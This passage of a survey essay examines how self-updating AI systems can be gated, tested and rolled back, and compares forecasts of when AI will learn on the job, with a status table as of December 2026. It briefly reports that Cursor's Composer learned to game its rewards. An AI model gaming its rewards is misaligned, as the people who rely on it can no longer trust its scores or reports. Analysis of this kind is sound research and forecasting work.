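Here p is the chance that a proposed update is helpful, a and b are the shares of helpful and harmful updates that the gate accepts, and G and L are the average gain and loss. Suppose 30% of proposed updates gain 1 point each and the rest lose 2 points each. Accepting everything loses an average of 1.1 points per proposal (0.3 − 1.4). A gate that accepts 80% of the helpful updates and 10% of the harmful ones gains an average of 0.1 points per proposal (0.24 − 0.14).

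A second test that also misses 10% of harmful updates would reduce the share that gets through to 1%, but only if its misses were independent of the first test's. If both tests miss the same updates, 10% still get through.

Strict gates also slow learning down. *PACE* (2026) describes small agents that proposed changes to themselves. When they kept every change that appeared to raise their score, they made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these were not real improvements. When changes had to pass a statistical test, the agents accepted fewer than one per run. The test protected them from adopting changes that only looked better by chance, but it also meant they learned little.

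Confirming a small improvement takes many test questions. If a model gets about 70% of questions right, the standard error of the difference between two versions, each tested on n separate questions, is √(0.42 ÷ n). For a 1-point improvement to be twice the standard error, each version must be tested on 16,800 questions. A 5-point improvement needs 672. Using the same questions for both versions usually reduces the number needed, but a gate will still tend to miss many of the small lessons an editor learns in the first year.

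Rollback means restoring an earlier version when an update goes wrong. It lets an operator release updates sooner, but users are the first to encounter any problems. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) compares rollback with a gate that screens updates, using simulated robot skills. The gate rejected an update if its average reward in 30 trials was more than 10% below the current version's. Rollback restored the previous version if performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

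A gradual decline could go undetected under both rules. If every update made the robot 5% worse, none would reach either threshold, but after ten updates its performance would fall to about 60% of the original (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Operators should therefore also compare each version with the one they originally certified. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes a limit of this kind on how far a model's safety may drift, but notes that measuring the drift during training takes a lot of computation.

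Rollback restores the software but can't undo what a model has already done. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that it won't repair an object that a robot has crushed. It also can't recall a confidential article that an office agent has sent to the wrong person. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends a limited trial between passing the tests and full release. A trial on a small share of real requests may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents, while one that can change records may need a person to approve its actions. If the agent learns anything more during the trial, the new version normally has to go through the tests again.

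With personal weights, all this testing could cost more than the storage. Suppose a million users each have an adapter that changes once a day, and testing one takes ten minutes on one chip:

1,000,000 × 10 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day ≈ 6,900 chips

Tests alone would keep these chips busy all day. Weekly updates would reduce the number to about 1,000, but a correction made on Monday might not reach the weights until the following week. A note could carry the correction until then, as the hippocampus keeps a new memory while the neocortex slowly learns it. But the note would take effect without any test of the weights, so the operator would still need some check on what users can teach the model through its notes.

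## How soon do researchers expect a solution, and how have their forecasts fared?

Forecasts of when AI will learn on the job run from the end of 2026 to about 2045. The spread comes partly from disagreement about the technology and partly from differences in what forecasters would accept as a solution, since hardly anyone has set a test as specific as six months at a magazine.

### Forecasts of learning on the job

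Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest forecast, predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, Transformer reports. He said this on the podcast *No Priors*, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). A "satisfying" solution could be a model that learns like an employee or just one with much better notes.

Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*, he saw a "good chance" of solving it within a year or two. He also guessed that in one to three years he would have no preference between a human video editor with six months' experience and an AI with the same experience. He called this a 50/50 hunch, but was at least 95% sure it would happen within ten years. One solution he mentioned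 was a longer context window, so his forecast could come true without any change to a model's weights.

Patel set a stricter standard in June 2025, giving even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job through practice "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". He saw no obvious way to add this ability to current models, but thought seven years was a long time in AI. Seven years earlier, OpenAI had just released its first GPT model.

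Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028. He expected AI to become better than people at programming first and then speed up research, so that an innovation due in 2032 at the normal pace would arrive within months. In the scenario, a company uses a clumsy solution in early 2027, fine-tuning its model every week and later every day, partly on data from real work. A more elegant method replaces it by the middle of the year.

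His forecast depended heavily on this acceleration. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* quotes his rough guess of 8% a year for a breakthrough, such as online learning, that would soon lead to superhuman programmers. At that rate, the chance of at least one between June 2025 and the end of 2028 is:

1 − 0.92^3.5 ≈ 25%

That is half of the 50% he gave for learning on the job, although the two events aren't quite the same.

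Ryan Greenblatt, who also replied to Patel, expected dramatic change around 2032, but with the steps in a different order. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research completely before it learns as much from each example as the best people do. Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel that continual learning is important. In their November 2025 interview, he estimated that it would take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman.

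Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is often quoted alongside them, but his forecast was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In October 2025 he said it was still a decade away. Mowshowitz reports that Karpathy spoke of a "decade of agents", whereas Greg Brockman of OpenAI had claimed that 2025 would be the year of agents. Karpathy thought the lack of continual learning was only one of the problems that would take a decade to fix.

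### What companies had released by December 2026

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, no leading public model changes its weights in response to one user's experience. Transformer reports that Google lets customers fine-tune its Gemini models with LoRA, but the customers must supply the examples. Cursor trains its models on the pooled reactions of all their users. Datawizz (2026) sells a service that turns users' edits and reopened support tickets into training data for a firm's own specialised model, then tests each update before releasing it. The company describes "continuous" as "configurable, not always-on".

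The leading laboratories don't appear to have reported having such a system internally either. Amodei said only that Anthropic was working on the problem. The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because companies can use a model for months before releasing it. Patel writes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an essay from August, that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it in June. The essay still treats continual learning as a future development.

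In an advertisement in his September discussion, Patel describes how his podcast team uses a product called Grok Bot. When an editor posts a rough cut, the program reads the transcript, consults a file of Patel's preferences and suggests edits. It therefore stores information about him in notes, the method he had criticised a year earlier. On 24 November, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 could solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor".

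| Forecaster | What would count as success | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | Nothing public fits an ordinary reading |
| Douglas and Bricken | An agent does a user's taxes on request | End of 2026 | No clear success |
| Amodei | One model learns on the job | February 2027 to February 2028 | Open |
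| Amodei | An AI editor equals a person after six months | February 2027 to February 2029 (even odds) | Open |
| Kokotajlo | AI learns on the job as a person does | End of 2028 (even odds) | Open |
| Patel | The same, for any white-collar work | 2032 (even odds) | Open |
| Sutskever | A system learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 | Open |

Douglas's forecast has less than four weeks left and will probably fail. Its best defence is that notes have improved a lot. *When Memories Get Good* predicted that notes and long contexts would make a modest kind of continual learning "quite useful over 2026 and 2027", and so far this looks right. One reason was that newer models had become better at ignoring notes that don't apply. But even with its best memory system, Claude Opus 4.8 failed 26% of the rounds in Apple's simulated office, a rate few employers would find satisfying.

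Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken also told Patel in 2025 that by the end of 2026 a user would be able to tell an AI to do their taxes. The AI would search through emails and orders, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form. Patel gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2028. Amodei said in February that scores on a test of computer use had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a little over a year. But in an essay later read on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel was still asking why computer use had improved so much more slowly than programming. In Epoch AI's trials, no model met the standard for an employee on any task, which also makes it doubtful that a firm could hand over a week of tax work.

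Patel's prediction about how the change would happen has been more accurate. He expected a "broken early version" of continual learning and plenty of warning before anyone solved the whole problem, because competition pushes laboratories to release innovations quickly. Cursor's Composer, which learned to game its rewards, fits the description of a broken early version well. Kokotajlo was also partly right, since frequent fine-tuning on real work arrived before 2027, though only in a narrow product.

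Some of Amodei's forecasts came true but mattered less than people expected. Around 2023, he predicted that within three years it would be hard to tell a model from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in February that this had come true, but he had assumed that such a model would also automate large parts of office work. Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code came true at Anthropic and some other companies. He now calls this a very weak criterion, because an engineer's job includes much more than writing code. An announcement that continual learning is solved could also matter less than people expect.

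### Why many forecasts became shorter in November

In early November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its findings from three months inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

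In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even under the group's most aggressive model. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, and himself puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

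Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

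These forecasts apply to continual learning only if we assume that automated researchers would solve it. Kokotajlo does assume this, saying in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that limitations such as the amount of data AI needs will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI takes over the research. Patel's new forecast depends on much the same assumption, which he had rejected in December 2025. He still thinks that models can't learn as people do, but now believes they can do AI research anyway because, as in mathematics, a computer can check the results.

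A rough calculation shows how much the acceleration could matter. Suppose that in November 2026 the solution was still 5.6 years away at the old pace, which would put it in the middle of 2032. If the faster pace applied to this problem and stayed constant, the dates would be:

| Speed of progress | Years remaining | Solution arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (old pace) | 5.6 | Mid-2032 |
| 1.3 times | 4.3 | Early 2031 |
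| 2 times | 2.8 | Autumn 2029 |
| 3 times | 1.9 | Autumn 2028 |

Any further acceleration would bring these dates forward. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* points out that METR's estimate covers improvement on "well-specified tasks". Learning from an editor's vague remarks is not a well-specified task. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better AI can keep making research much faster with a fixed supply of computing power and data. In the same discussion with Kokotajlo, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median forecast for full automation is 2040.

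### What could make a solution come sooner or later

Models have improved very fast at the kinds of learning that researchers can test quickly. Patel suggests measuring how soon an AI masters a video game it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3 measures something similar, and the best scores rose from near zero to near 100% during 2026. An automated researcher could try thousands of ideas against a test like this.

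The six-month test is much slower. From December 2026 to the end of 2028, a laboratory could run only four such tests one after another. It could run many at once, but then it couldn't use the results of one to improve the next. Patel makes the related point that a thousand copies of an agent can practice the same programming task from identical starting points, but nobody can replay an election a thousand times to find out which decision won it. In the METR post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that models' abilities are getting harder to measure even in AI research.

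Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and that almost none of this use improves the model. In his August essay, he predicts that a model with months of experience at a firm would be as hard to replace as an experienced employee, so its maker could charge more. A maker with more users would also collect more experience, which would further improve its model.

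So far, however, much of the money has gone into a rival approach, training models with purchased data and practice environments. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts the industry that sells these at $10 billion. If models trained this way learn well enough within a long context, companies may see little need to change the weights. Greenblatt suggested in 2025 that developers hadn't tried more ambitious learning methods in ordinary products because easier improvements were available elsewhere. As these run out, continual learning could become a higher priority. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI has advanced faster but that each unit of progress has cost more.

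Researchers have studied forgetting since McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989, but they may have spent much of that time on the wrong goal. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, argues that the field focused on the wrong problems. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, question the common assumption that a lifelong learner should come as close as possible to a model trained on all its tasks together. If they are right, slow progress in the past is a weaker reason for pessimism about solving the useful version of the problem.

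The amount of data models need may be a more serious obstacle. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI will probably need new paradigms to learn much more from each example. Beren Millidge considers a 2036 without superintelligence unlikely, but his scenario for it also assumes that nobody has solved continual learning by then.

Safety and serving costs are more likely to delay the release of a product than the discovery behind it. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many evaluation and alignment methods would have to change first. Separate weights for each user would also be expensive if small LoRA adapters were not enough. Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 pieces of text at once with the same weights. A large firm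 could generate that much work, but a single user with a full set of personal weights might need over 100 times as much computing power per answer. A laboratory could therefore have a working system well before the public does, and large firms might get access before individual users.

### Forecasts of common sense and household robots

Few researchers have predicted when AI will have common sense. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* comes closest, describing one participant who expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to raise economic growth above 5%, partly because models had improved slowly at common-sense reasoning and routine physical tasks. Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, expected 10 to 15 years. Both forecasts are about growth, and common sense is only one reason for the longer one, so we couldn't tell from growth above 5% whether models had acquired it. Slow progress on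 common sense has also become a weaker reason for that forecast, because the best models have since reached the human average on SimpleBench.

Some forecasts about robots are easier to check. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. He also expects it to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store. Douglas's prediction that robotics would "start working much, much faster than people expect" can't be scored without knowing what people expected.

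Patel argued in December 2025 that learning is the main obstacle in robotics too. He reasoned that people need very little practice to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware must already be good enough, and a machine that learned like a person would largely solve robotics. But Erdil's forecast could come true without such a machine. Developers can record people folding laundry in a thousand homes and train a robot on the recordings, and the robot might still be unable to learn where a particular family keeps its towels.

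### Employers and definitions

The people who know most about unreleased systems often have a financial interest in what the public believes about them. Douglas and Amodei work for Anthropic, which is preparing to go public and, as invertedpassion notes, benefits from appearing to accelerate. Anthropic also supplied the data for METR's study and had parts of the public report redacted. Some sceptics work for its competitors. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions doubts from employees there and at Google DeepMind, including the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR did rule out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration in late 2025, but outsiders can't check this fully.

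Sutskever and Sutton have the opposite interest, since each runs a company that depends on current methods being inadequate. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down, and a short timeline makes their case more urgent. Employers don't fully determine forecasts, though. Erdil works at a leading laboratory and has one of the longest timelines here. Shapira reports in *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius* that Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to work on AI that improves itself, but taking the job doesn't show that he has shortened his forecast.

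Even honest forecasters with the same information could disagree about whether a prediction had come true. Suppose that in 2028 Anthropic releases a model that can keep a year of a magazine's work in its context window. Amodei could reasonably say Anthropic had solved the problem. Patel would want to know whether the model edited as well as someone who had worked there for six months, and whether it could do as well in any other office job. Sutton would probably say it still wasn't learning, because its weights hadn't changed all year.
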